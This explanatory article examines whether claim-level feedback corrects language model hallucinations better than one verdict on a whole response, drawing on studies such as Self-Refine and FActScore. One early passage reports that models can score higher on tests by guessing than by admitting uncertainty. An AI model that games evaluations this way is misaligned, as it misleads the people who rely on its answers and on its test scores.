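# Fine-grained and response-level refinement of language model outputs: why one verdict on a mixed response is a poor guide to correcting it

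## Refinement, feedback and the argument for smaller units

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its answers can be fluent but wrong. One remedy is refinement, in which the same model or another judge comments on a finished response (the whole text given in answer to one request), and a model then rewrites the response using those comments. Refinement changes the text but not the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

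Response-level feedback, or coarse feedback, is one judgement on the whole response. Fine-grained feedback consists of separate judgements on its parts, such as sentences, phrases or single statements. Some researchers argue that fine-grained feedback leads to better corrections, because a response often mixes true and false statements and a single judgement does not show which ones are false.

The false statements are usually called hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for one researcher's PhD dissertation and three dates for the same person's birthday, all of them wrong. OpenAI traces such errors to two causes. First, a model can learn spelling from text because it follows regular patterns, but a rarely mentioned birthday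 follows no pattern. Second, most tests of language models count only right answers, so a model can score higher by guessing than by saying "I don't know". Newer models still have large gaps in what they know. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the highest accuracy is 68%. The other 32% includes questions the model declined to answer as well as those it got wrong.

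### A response with true and false claims

Chen, Gan and Purver (2026), in *Fine-Refine*, open their case for fine-grained feedback with a question about football. A user asks how many of the teams in the 2012 Campeonato Baiano, the championship of the Brazilian state of Bahia, the model can name. The model answers that 16 teams took part and that notable ones included Bahia, Cuiabá Esporte Clube and Esporte Clube Bahia. The researchers' system splits this answer into four claims, a claim being a short statement that a reader can check by itself:

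- 16 teams took part in the 2012 Campeonato Baiano.
- The notable teams included Bahia.
- The notable teams included Cuiabá Esporte Clube.
- The notable teams included Esporte Clube Bahia.

The claim about Cuiabá is false because that club is from a different state, Mato Grosso. The first claim is also false because twelve clubs played in the championship. The claims about Bahia and Esporte Clube Bahia are both true, but they name the same club. This is a mixed response, meaning it contains at least one true claim and at least one false one. Splitting a response into claims like this is called decomposition.

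### The refinement loop

The usual starting point for work on refinement is a method that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built from a single model and three prompts. Let x be the request, M the model, yₜ the response after t rewrites and fₜ the feedback on it. The method then runs as follows:

1. Draft: y₀ = M(drafting prompt, x)
2. Feedback: fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)
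3. Rewrite: yₜ₊₁ = M(rewriting prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback indicates that nothing more needs fixing or the loop reaches a set number of rounds, at most four in most of the experiments. The rewriting prompt includes all earlier drafts and comments so that the model does not repeat a mistake. The model that rewrites the draft is called the refiner. In Self-Refine, the same model also writes the first draft and criticises it.

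Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and report an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single draft. The gains varied widely between tasks. In dialogue, GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. In grade-school mathematics, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. The problem in mathematics was the feedback, as ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of the answers. When the experimenters used the known solutions to select only wrong answers for rewriting, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points. *ATLAS* (2026) reports the same problem in a later test of the loop, where the feedback model accepted the first draft on most questions, which ended the process.

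These results may not apply to correcting factual errors, because the largest gains came on tasks where a judge chose the better of two texts, and none of the seven tasks measured whether the factual claims in a response were true.

In an experiment on the feedback itself, Madaan and colleagues compared their normal feedback, which was meant to name concrete phrases and propose a concrete change, with generic advice such as "improve the efficiency of the code" and with rewriting without feedback.

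| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The order is the same in every row, but the paper's confidence intervals are about ±3.5 points for the code score and ±8 points for the acronyms, so only the sentiment task shows a clear difference between specific and generic feedback. A second test on that task also supports specific feedback. When the feedback was only "something is wrong", without identifying the words that needed changing, judges preferred the refined review 73% of the time, down from 85%.

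The researchers also read 35 cases in which the loop failed, all from code and mathematics. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in only 6% the refiner mishandled good feedback. The sample is small, but it suggests that these models found it harder to locate errors and choose suitable fixes than to act on good feedback.

That does not hold for every model. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ruled out bad feedback by using tasks that a simple program can check, such as writing a text of an exact length or placing given words in given positions. After each attempt, the program reported every remaining violation. Across 19 models with up to eight revisions each, the average success rate ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Large gaps remained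 when different models started from the same draft, so using feedback is a skill of its own. The best current models have nearly mastered it on these tasks. Correcting a fact requires more, however, because a refiner told that "16 teams" is false still has to find the right number, whereas feedback such as "twelve words too long" already states the remedy.

### Unit, specificity and source

Discussions of coarse and fine feedback often conflate three properties that can vary separately: the unit the judge assesses, how specific the comment is, and where the judgement comes from.

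The unit is whatever receives its own verdict, whether a response, a sentence or a claim. The verdict is a label, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and the model or procedure that assigns it is the verifier. Changing the unit can change the results for the same responses. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest error rate of the five per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests, and a refusal names no packages. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* also gives rates per claim and per response.

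Specificity is how much information a comment gives about the fault. A judge who has read the whole football answer could write either "This answer contains errors" or "Cuiabá plays in Mato Grosso, so remove it", but only the second comment identifies a faulty claim and how to fix it. A verdict on a single claim can still be unspecific. The label "refuted" beside "16 teams took part" shows where the error is but doesn't give the correct number.

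How much specific feedback helps seems to depend on the task. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) had GPT-4o write database queries and gave it either a verdict on the whole query or a comment that pointed to the faulty part. With the verdict alone, it got correct results on 61.0% of one standard question set and 90.7% of another. Pointing to the fault did better on both, but took an average of 3.1 rounds of revision instead of 2.3. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to construct networks that met stated constraints. Full details of every violated constraint raised the quality score by 0.061 over blind retries, and a bare pass or fail accounted for 0.046 of that gain. A coarse verdict can therefore be useful, because a refiner that knows only that something is wrong can sometimes find the fault by itself.

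Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer the most informative comparison in *RefineBench*, because they gave models the missing knowledge in stages. Their test has 1,000 problems from law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and a response passes only if it meets them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 29.5% of its first attempts and 31.3% after five turns of refining without help. Its pass rate was 75.8% when it could see the criteria but not which ones its response had failed, and 94.7% when it was told which ones had failed. When models received feedback on only half of the criteria in a further experiment, they fixed the problems the feedback named but improved much less on the rest.

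This is good evidence that naming the failed points helps a capable refiner, but it probably overstates how much a fact-checker's verdicts would help. Lee and colleagues derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed item may reveal part of the solution.

A judgement comes either from the model itself or from something outside it, such as a retrieved document, a program or another model. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main limit of self-criticism is that internal feedback cannot identify what is missing when an error stems from a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that has placed Cuiabá in the wrong championship may well miss the error when it rereads its answer. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), describes a general move since Self-Refine from free-form self-criticism towards structured or verified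 signals. How far models can correct themselves without evidence is a separate dispute, and it concerns the reliability of verdicts on units of any size.

Once the three properties are separated, the common description of Self-Refine as a response-level method fits its dialogue task well but some others less well. In the dialogue task, the model scored each response as a whole on ten qualities, including relevance, helpfulness, safety and fluency, but not truth. In other tasks the feedback was far more specific. A comment on slow code identified a particular loop as the cause, and comments on a review specified the words to change. Madaan and colleagues list the ability to locate errors among the method's advantages.

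So a critic that reads the whole response can name a faulty claim, but Self-Refine has no step that forces the critic to consider every claim. A free comment on the football answer might catch Cuiabá and miss the number of teams, while a verifier that works through the list must return a verdict on each of the four claims. That is the real difference between the two approaches, and a fair experiment would change the unit of feedback while keeping its specificity and source the same. Self-Refine's own comparison of specific and generic feedback instead varies only the specificity. Chen and colleagues took one step towards a fair test by giving their Self-Refine baseline a factual judgement drawn from the same evidence as their own method.

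### The argument in six premises

Chen and colleagues put the case against response-level feedback in a sentence: a response may contain both correct and incorrect facts, which makes the feedback "noisy and inefficient". Their method takes several further things for granted. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Many responses are mixed.
2. One verdict on a mixed response hides which of its claims are false.
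3. Because the refiner lacks this information, its corrections are worse.
4. A model can split a response into claims without serious loss of meaning.
5. A verifier can judge the separate claims reliably.
6. A refiner can use the verdicts to repair the false claims and keep the true ones.

If all six premises hold, feedback on claims should produce better corrections than feedback on whole responses. The first three describe a defect in coarse feedback, and the last three are needed to show that smaller units fix it. Premise 2 is almost true by logic alone when the verdict is only a label, but it is weaker when the verdict includes a comment that names the fault. Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, since a strong refiner may infer what the verdict left out, as GPT-4o-mini partly did with its networks. The following sections test the premises against harder cases and the experiments.

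The football answer casts some doubt on premises 5 and 6. The corrected version that Chen and colleagues print says that 16 teams took part and that the notable ones included Bahia. The correction removed Cuiabá and the second mention of Bahia, so the user, who wanted the names of the teams, gets only one. It also kept the wrong number of teams. Either the verifier failed to refute that claim, which is a problem for premise 5, or the refiner left a refuted claim standing, which is a problem for premise 6. Factual precision, the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports, stayed at one half, with two of four claims true before the correction and one of two after it.

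## What one verdict on a mixed response loses

Coarse feedback can hide false claims among true ones only if responses contain both. How often they do depends on how many claims a response makes and how accurate the model is. Let a response have n claims, each true with probability p, and suppose that errors fall independently, so that one false claim makes another neither more nor less likely. All the claims are then true with probability pⁿ, and all are false with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Every other response is mixed:

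share of mixed responses = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.95 and n = 20, the probability of a mixed response is about 64%. At p = 0.99 and n = 100 it is about 63%, although each claim is a fifth as likely to be false. The results are close because the average number of false claims per response, n(1 − p), is one in both cases. A model that becomes five times as accurate and writes five times as much will produce mixed responses about as often as before. The argument for fine-grained feedback does not apply to responses with a single claim, because they can never be mixed.

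### When errors cluster

Real errors are not independent. A model may be accurate on one topic and unreliable on another, and a mistake early in a text can be repeated later. Both effects concentrate false claims in fewer responses. Suppose the model with 95% accuracy and 20 claims per response reaches 99% on three quarters of its topics and only 83% on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but the share of mixed responses falls from 64% to 38%, and the average number of false claims in each mixed response rises from 1.6 to 2.6. In the extreme case, where the claims in a response are either all true or all false, no response is mixed and one verdict loses nothing.

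How much errors cluster in practice can be worked out from a study of financial writing. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies. They split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each claim against the company documents that the agent had worked from. The documents contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The paper prints the formula for independent errors and declines to predict anything with it, because errors may cluster. Putting the paper's figures into the formula shows the size of the effect:

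| Agent | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Memos with a refuted claim, if errors were independent | Memos with a refuted claim, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% |

The formula is too high by only a few points for three of the agents, but by more for Codex. Codex had the highest share of refuted claims but the lowest share of affected memos, because its affected memos contained 3.02 refuted claims on average, about twice as many as the other agents'. In 132 cases, Codex wrote that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. Its Home Depot memo makes this mistake about comparable sales growth in three separate sections, so one oversight produces several false claims.

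These figures have errors in both directions. Human reviewers upheld 188 of 200 "refuted" labels, so a few of the affected memos probably contain no false claims. The verifier left 5% to 11% of each agent's claims unresolved, and some of those may be false.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) examines an AI-written autobiography with an entry for each day of a year and traces its clustered errors to their source. Of the 19 entries that contradicted the record of the person's life, 14 fell in April, August and December. Nine false premises kept recurring, including children who did not exist and a career as an ocean sailor. These counts are rough because they rest on keyword searches. Uneven knowledge also matters. *IUQ* (2026) reports that models mix faithful and fabricated claims more often when they write about lesser-known people than about popular topics.

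### Error rates per claim and per response

OpenAI has published both kinds of rate for several models. OpenAI's chart for GPT-5 covers prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use, with web browsing switched on:

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
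| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The response-level column counts only responses with at least one major error, so it understates how many responses are mixed. A gpt-5-thinking response averaged about 7.5 claims. At an error rate of 4.5% per claim, independent errors would put at least one false claim in about 29% of responses. The reported figure is only 4.8% because some responses have only minor errors, because errors cluster in the same responses, or both. The chart doesn't show how much each contributes.

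OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, uses the same two measures. Aigazine, an online outlet, reports rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. The GPT-5 Thinking rates differ so much from the 4.5% and 4.8% in the earlier chart that figures from different cards should not be read as a trend. Within the newer set, the response rate is about seven times the claim rate. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, this is because most responses contain many claims.

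For the same reason, progress looks slower when measured per response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* compares that model with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error, because a response with two false claims still contains an error if the newer model gets only one of them right. If errors were independent and the two models' responses equally long, these reductions would imply about 1.6 false claims per GPT-5.2 response. That is a high number, but choosing prompts with reported errors favors hard ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses conversations that users had flagged, and it reports how often a response contains any error but gives no error rate per claim.

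The 99% accuracy per claim in the second calculation above is realistic. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* puts gpt-5-thinking at 0.7% to 1.0% false claims on three tests of long factual answers. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives a range of 1.1% to 3.7%. At the upper ends of these ranges, if errors are independent, 18% of 20-claim answers would be mixed when the model can browse and 53% when it can't.

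Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, offer the widest recent comparison from outside the big laboratories. They ran 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, on 230 financial questions from real users. A claim counted as hallucinated only if nothing in the agent's own record of searches and calculations supported it and outside evidence refuted it. Errors that an agent had copied from a bad source therefore do not count. Five of the 18 show the range:

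| Model and harness | Claims per response | Hallucinated claims | Responses with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32.1 | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code CLI | 56.0 | 0.40% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, WorkBuddy | 41.6 | 0.92% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 126.8 | 0.62% | 41.7% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49.0 | 2.13% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek's model made fewer false claims per hundred on the Pi harness than on WorkBuddy, yet more of its answers on Pi contained at least one, because they contained three times as many claims. The number of claims had a similar effect within a single system. Zhou and colleagues sorted Kimi K3's answers into four groups by number of claims and counted the answers with at least one unconfirmed claim, one that the audit had refuted as a hallucination or failed to verify. The share of such answers rose from 43% in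 the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

Mixed responses are therefore common in long answers from many current systems, but not all. Fewer than one in a hundred of GPT-6 Astra's answers to these questions contained a hallucinated claim. The errors are also concentrated. In every combination, the tenth of the questions with the most unconfirmed claims accounted for 38% to 93% of all such claims. One verdict per response can therefore be a good way to choose which answers to examine more closely, even if it is a poor guide to what to change in them.

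### Three meanings of "noisy"

Chen and colleagues call response-level feedback noisy. This could mean that the verdict doesn't show where the errors are, that it is wrong more often than a verdict on a single claim, or that it leads the refiner to introduce errors into claims that were true.

Missing location is the easiest of these to measure. A pass-or-fail verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a response has eight claims and the refiner has been told that exactly two are false. There are 28 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits. If the refiner has not been told how many are false, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of true and false, and the verdict "fail" rules out only the one in which every claim is true. The method of Chen and colleagues allows three labels per claim, so its labels for eight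 claims can form 3⁸ = 6,561 patterns and carry up to 12.7 bits.

*LLMRefine* (2023) uses a model to pinpoint errors, but it also allows other forms of feedback, such as a number. A number doesn't show where the errors are. If a response makes eight claims and its score is 75%, meaning that two are false, the refiner still can't determine from the score which of the 28 possible pairs is the false one.

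A single verdict on a mixed response is ambiguous, and repeating it doesn't help. Having several judges vote, or one judge repeat the measurement, reduces random error, but even a perfectly accurate judge could answer "fail" a hundred times without identifying which claim is wrong. A refiner that knows the subject may still work out the errors itself, as GPT-4o-mini partly did with its networks.

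A single verdict on a whole response can rest on as much evidence as separate verdicts on its claims. The usual worry is that it has to cover many topics with too little evidence on each, which would make it less accurate, and so noisy in the ordinary sense. Chen and colleagues fetch four Wikipedia passages for every claim, and their responses average 8.22 claims, so a typical response gets about 33 passages. A judge that searched once for the whole response and read only four passages would have no evidence on most of the claims, but a judge of whole responses could read all 33.

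A second cause is harder to remove. Suppose a judge checks each claim separately, wrongly doubts one true claim in twenty, and fails any response that contains a claim it doubts. It will fail 64% of responses made up of 20 true claims. The calculation is the same as at the start of the section, with the judge's mistakes in place of the writer's. The judge's separate verdicts would be right for 19 of the 20 claims on average, but combining them into one label loses most of that accuracy. *FineDialFact* (2025) contrasts one label for a whole dialogue response with a label for each fact in it.

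Some evidence suggests that people also find the broader judgement harder. Financial experts recruited by Zhou and colleagues agreed with one another on 90% of verdicts about whether outside evidence supported a claim, but on only 71% of choices between two complete answers. The comparison is loose, because choosing the better answer involves taste as well as accuracy. It is more directly relevant to training, where developers often use such choices as the signal.

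The third fault is that refinement can damage true claims. Chen and colleagues found that three rounds of Self-Refine lowered Mistral-7B's share of supported claims from 86.8% to 77.1% on OpendialKG, a set of conversations about books and films. This share excludes claims that the verifier could not settle. The same procedure raised the share in the other five combinations of model and dataset, so damage on this scale is an exception.

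In the same tests, Qwen3-8B's share of supported claims also fell on the second dataset, HybriDialogue, from 73.2% to 61.3% after one round of Self-Refine. The score for how well its responses fitted the conversation fell at the same time, from 2.88 to 1.04, and both recovered in the next round. The first rewrites were probably not proper responses, which is a fault of the procedure rather than a refiner spoiling facts. In any case, scores like these cannot show whether a refiner broke true claims or added new false ones.

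### A model of repair and damage

A small model shows when rewriting does more harm than good. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the studies. Rewriting a false claim makes it true with probability g, and rewriting a true claim makes it false with probability b. Take a response with six true claims and two false ones, and let g = 0.5 and b = 0.2. If the refiner rewrites everything, the expected change in the number of true claims is

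2 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.2

The response gets slightly worse. The refiner is more than twice as likely to correct a false claim as to make a true one false, but the response contains three times as many true claims as false ones.

Now let a verifier flag claims first, so that the refiner rewrites only those. The verifier catches a false claim with probability r = 0.8, its detection rate, and wrongly flags a true one with probability a = 0.1, its false-alarm rate. The expected change becomes

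0.8 × 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 6 × 0.2 = +0.68

The verifier's misses cost 0.2 repairs, but its restraint prevents 1.08 breakages. In general, if a share p of the claims is true, rewriting the flagged claims gives a net gain when r(1 − p)g is greater than apb. Rearranged, the condition is

r/a > pb / ((1 − p)g)

The left side describes how well the verifier tells false claims from true ones, and in the example it is 8. The right side rises steeply as drafts improve:

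| Share of claims that are true | Ratio r/a needed | Change per 100 claims, rewriting flagged claims | Change per 100 claims, rewriting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.2 | +8.5 | −2.5 |
| 95% | 7.6 | +0.1 | −16.5 |
| 99% | 39.6 | −1.6 | −19.3 |

A verifier that is very useful on a poor draft is nearly useless when the draft is 95% accurate and harmful when it is 99% accurate. More accurate drafts need more precise verifiers, because almost everything that an imprecise verifier flags in them is true. A pass-or-fail verdict on the whole response can stop the refiner from changing responses that are entirely true, but it doesn't protect the true claims in a mixed response.

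Strict verifiers can meet the condition even on good drafts. Luo and colleagues' verifier marks a claim as refuted only when the evidence matches the claim's company, period, units and accounting basis and directly contradicts it. It refuted 1.4% of all claims, and reviewers upheld 94% of the refuted labels they sampled, so it wrongly refuted roughly one true claim in 1,200. With g and b as above and about 1.3% of the claims false, such a verifier would do more good than harm even if it caught only 3% of the false ones. However, a verifier this strict may miss many errors, and the study did not measure how many it missed.

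A verifier that treats missing support as proof of falsehood does much worse. In the financial test by Zhou and colleagues, 14.8% of GPT-6 Astra's claims were true but had no support in the agent's own record, and only 0.03% were hallucinated. Flagging every unsupported claim would catch all the hallucinated ones, but with a ratio r/a of about 7, when a draft that accurate needs a ratio above 1,300. Across the 18 combinations, 43% to 91% of such flags would have been on claims that later proved true.

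The model's weakest assumption is that the refiner breaks one in five of the true claims it rewrites (b = 0.2). A careful refiner that receives the whole text may leave most of it alone. If b is 0.02, rewriting everything in the eight-claim example gains 0.88 true claims and rewriting only the flagged claims gains 0.79, because the false claims the verifier misses now matter more than the true claims the refiner breaks. The two approaches break even when b is about 0.037. Fine-grained feedback therefore protects true claims most when the refiner often breaks the claims it rewrites. False alarms might also raise b, since a refiner may follow a wrong verdict. But even if the refiner broke every true claim the verifier flagged, the example would still show a gain of 0.2 true claims.

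Researchers can lower b directly. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) tells all its refiners to edit as little as possible and trains some of them on a balanced set of faulty and faultless responses so that they learn to copy the faultless ones unchanged.

*Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) used one model to flag doubtful words in captions of aerial photographs and another, Gemma-4-26B, to rewrite the captions. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the photographs fell from 7.0% to 2.7%, and the share of captions mentioning at least one such object fell from 47.9% to 19.5%. This is a large improvement given that Gemma-4-26B could not see the photographs, but showing how much the flags contributed would require a comparison with rewrites made without them.

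### A judge that reads the whole response

A capable judge that reads the whole response can locate the errors in it, so it can give more detailed feedback than a pass or fail. OpenAI measures factual errors with a model that has web access and identifies the errors in each response. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the auditing model judged all the claims of an answer in one session, with access to the full answer and the agent's record. It agreed with the experts on 92% of verdicts about outside evidence, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another.

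This is a good reply to the view that a judge must see each claim in isolation. But it does not support the single verdict, because a judge that lists the false claims is already giving fine-grained feedback. It is still disputed whether a separate step has to split the response first. The auditor worked from another model's list of claims and was instructed to give a verdict on every one.

Reading the whole text helps when errors share a cause. A judge that reads the whole autobiography can see that the children never existed and reject the premise once. A verifier that works claim by claim must refute each mention of "the kids" separately, and may find no evidence about some of them. But a judge can also overlook errors. If it objects to Codex's statement about Home Depot's sales growth in only one of the three sections where it appears, the refiner may leave the other two unchanged.

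Long answers make an oversight more likely. The affected answers from DeepSeek's model on Pi contained about two hallucinated claims each, in answers that averaged 127 claims, and identifying two claims among 127 takes about 13 bits of information. Experiments are needed to show whether a strong model can do that without a separate detector, and a fair one would compare r/a for both kinds of judge on the same answers.

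## The unit to check: sentence, span or single claim

A verifier can return separate verdicts only if the response divides into parts that are each true or false by themselves. Premise 4 assumes that a model can divide a response this way without serious loss of meaning. The first half of the premise, which concerns the parts themselves, fails if nobody can define them or if models often identify them incorrectly.

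### Four ways to divide a sentence

Suppose a response contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1921." The only mistake is the last year, which should be 1911. A system could divide the sentence in four ways:

| Unit | What it is | Result | Where the error shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Text up to a full stop | The whole sentence | In a unit with two true statements |
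| Span | A stretch of the original words | "in 1921" | Exactly where it is |
| Claim | A short statement that a reader can check by itself | Curie was born in Warsaw. Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics in 1903. Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1921. | In the third claim |
| Triple | A subject, a relation and an object | (Curie, born in, Warsaw), (Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics), (Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) | Nowhere |

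The triples don't capture the error because a triple has no separate place for a date. A fourth triple, (Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded for, 1921), would not help because there was a chemistry prize for 1921, which Frederick Soddy won. *TriQua* (2026) adds qualifiers to triples so that the year stays attached to the right prize.

A span marks the error most precisely, but a verifier can't look up "in 1921" without the rest of the sentence. A claim can serve as a search query, but it is often a paraphrase, so the refiner has to work out which words in the response it came from.

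The choice of unit also changes the score a text receives. The Curie sentence has a factual precision of 0 out of 1 by sentence, 2 out of 3 by claim and 3 out of 3 by triple. If each year is a separate claim, the score is 4 out of 5. Percentages from systems that split text differently are therefore not comparable.

### The FActScore procedure

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the procedure that most later systems adapt. Their unit is the atomic fact, "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". They found sentences too large, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. The procedure has four steps:

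1. Ask a model for a biography of each of 183 people who have a Wikipedia page, and set refusals aside.
2. Prompt InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to list the facts in each biography, and have people correct the lists.
3. Have other people label each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.
4. Compute the factual precision of each response, and average it over all responses.

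The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The published label counts show that the denominator includes irrelevant facts, so they lower a model's score. Without them, PerplexityAI would score about 85% and ChatGPT about 65%. The choice of which statements to count as units can therefore change a score by 14 points.

The automatic version sends InstructGPT's lists of facts straight to a verifier, because Min and colleagues found them close to human ones. Using the score means assuming that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions, and they warn against using the score on open-ended or debatable text.

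### How much is one piece of information?

The definition leaves the size of a fact open. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) ask how many facts "The dog was brown and very tall" contains. They wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents, covering pronouns, conditions and conjunctions, and revised them several times. Agreement still varied widely, between people and between seven language models. The human comparison covered only three documents and two annotators, and none of the models is recent. But Schmidt and colleagues identify a cause that does not depend on the model, which is that facts that stand alone tend to be long and short ones often rely on unstated information.

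Methods for splitting text into claims can differ widely on the same short passage. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025), three existing prompts split two sentences about what the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini did after retiring into 7, 8 and 11 claims, while the paper's own method left them as two.

### How splitting goes wrong

The simplest fault is lost context. If a response about Andy Murray and Wimbledon continues "He won it twice" and a claim copies those words, the verifier can't tell which player or tournament is meant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found this fault in FActScore's lists, which included "His notable film credits include The Game" with nothing to identify the person.

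Splitting text too finely produces claims that overlap or are trivial. SAFE, a 2024 fact-checking system, split one phrase about Napoleon's last home into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If Longwood House were not a Napoleonic museum, that one mistake would make the last three claims false. The first claim would still be true and raise the score, as would another of SAFE's claims, "3.2 is a number".

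If the units are too large, one verdict can still cover both correct and incorrect details. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checked veterinary answers against the excerpts they cite. One claim in its data gives both the dose of a painkiller and how often the animals received it. If only the interval were wrong, an error label on the claim would cover the dose too, and a refiner might change both.

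Splitting a sentence into claims can also change its meaning. Another of the veterinary answers says that old age combined with a structural brain lesion signals a higher risk of early death. The list of claims includes this, but it also says that old age alone and the lesion alone signal a higher risk. If the verifier refutes one of these extra claims, the refiner has to correct something the response never said.

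Omitted claims are worse for correction than for scoring. If the list for the Curie sentence left out the chemistry prize, every remaining claim would be true and the refiner would have no reason to change anything. Invented claims point the refiner to errors that do not exist. Reducing one fault seems to increase the other. Kartáč and colleagues report that *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) found that FActScore produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims from medical answers, while VeriScore, which extracts claims more selectively, often omitted some.

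Finally, a splitter may treat opinions as facts. SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" as a claim to be checked. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that five were subjective, including a journalist's praise for an actor, which the system had copied as if it were its own statement. Evidence cannot settle such claims, so a refiner has no correct version to replace them with.

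### Making a claim stand alone

Decontextualisation restores lost context by rewriting a claim so that it means the same alone as it did in the response. "He won it twice" becomes "Andy Murray won the Wimbledon singles title twice". But replacing pronouns with names is not always enough. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A verifier that looks up her name and the medal can find evidence about another Ann Jansson and mark the false claim as supported.

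Adding too much detail to a claim causes the opposite mistake. If the claim describes her as the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF, the evidence must confirm her birth date and club as well as the medal. A page that leaves out her birth date no longer supports the claim, even if the rest is true.

Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose the molecular fact, which has to meet two conditions. Under decontextuality, the rewritten claim must identify its people, events and circumstances without help from the response. Under minimality, it should be the version that the most documents would support. If M is the set of rewrites that meet the first condition, and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support the rewrite m, the best choice is

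m* = argmax |E(m)|, for m in M

No system can search every document, so the method approximates that search with two prompts. In the first, GPT-4 checks whether the name is ambiguous and what kind of detail, such as a profession, would resolve the ambiguity. In the second, it rewrites the claim to include that detail.

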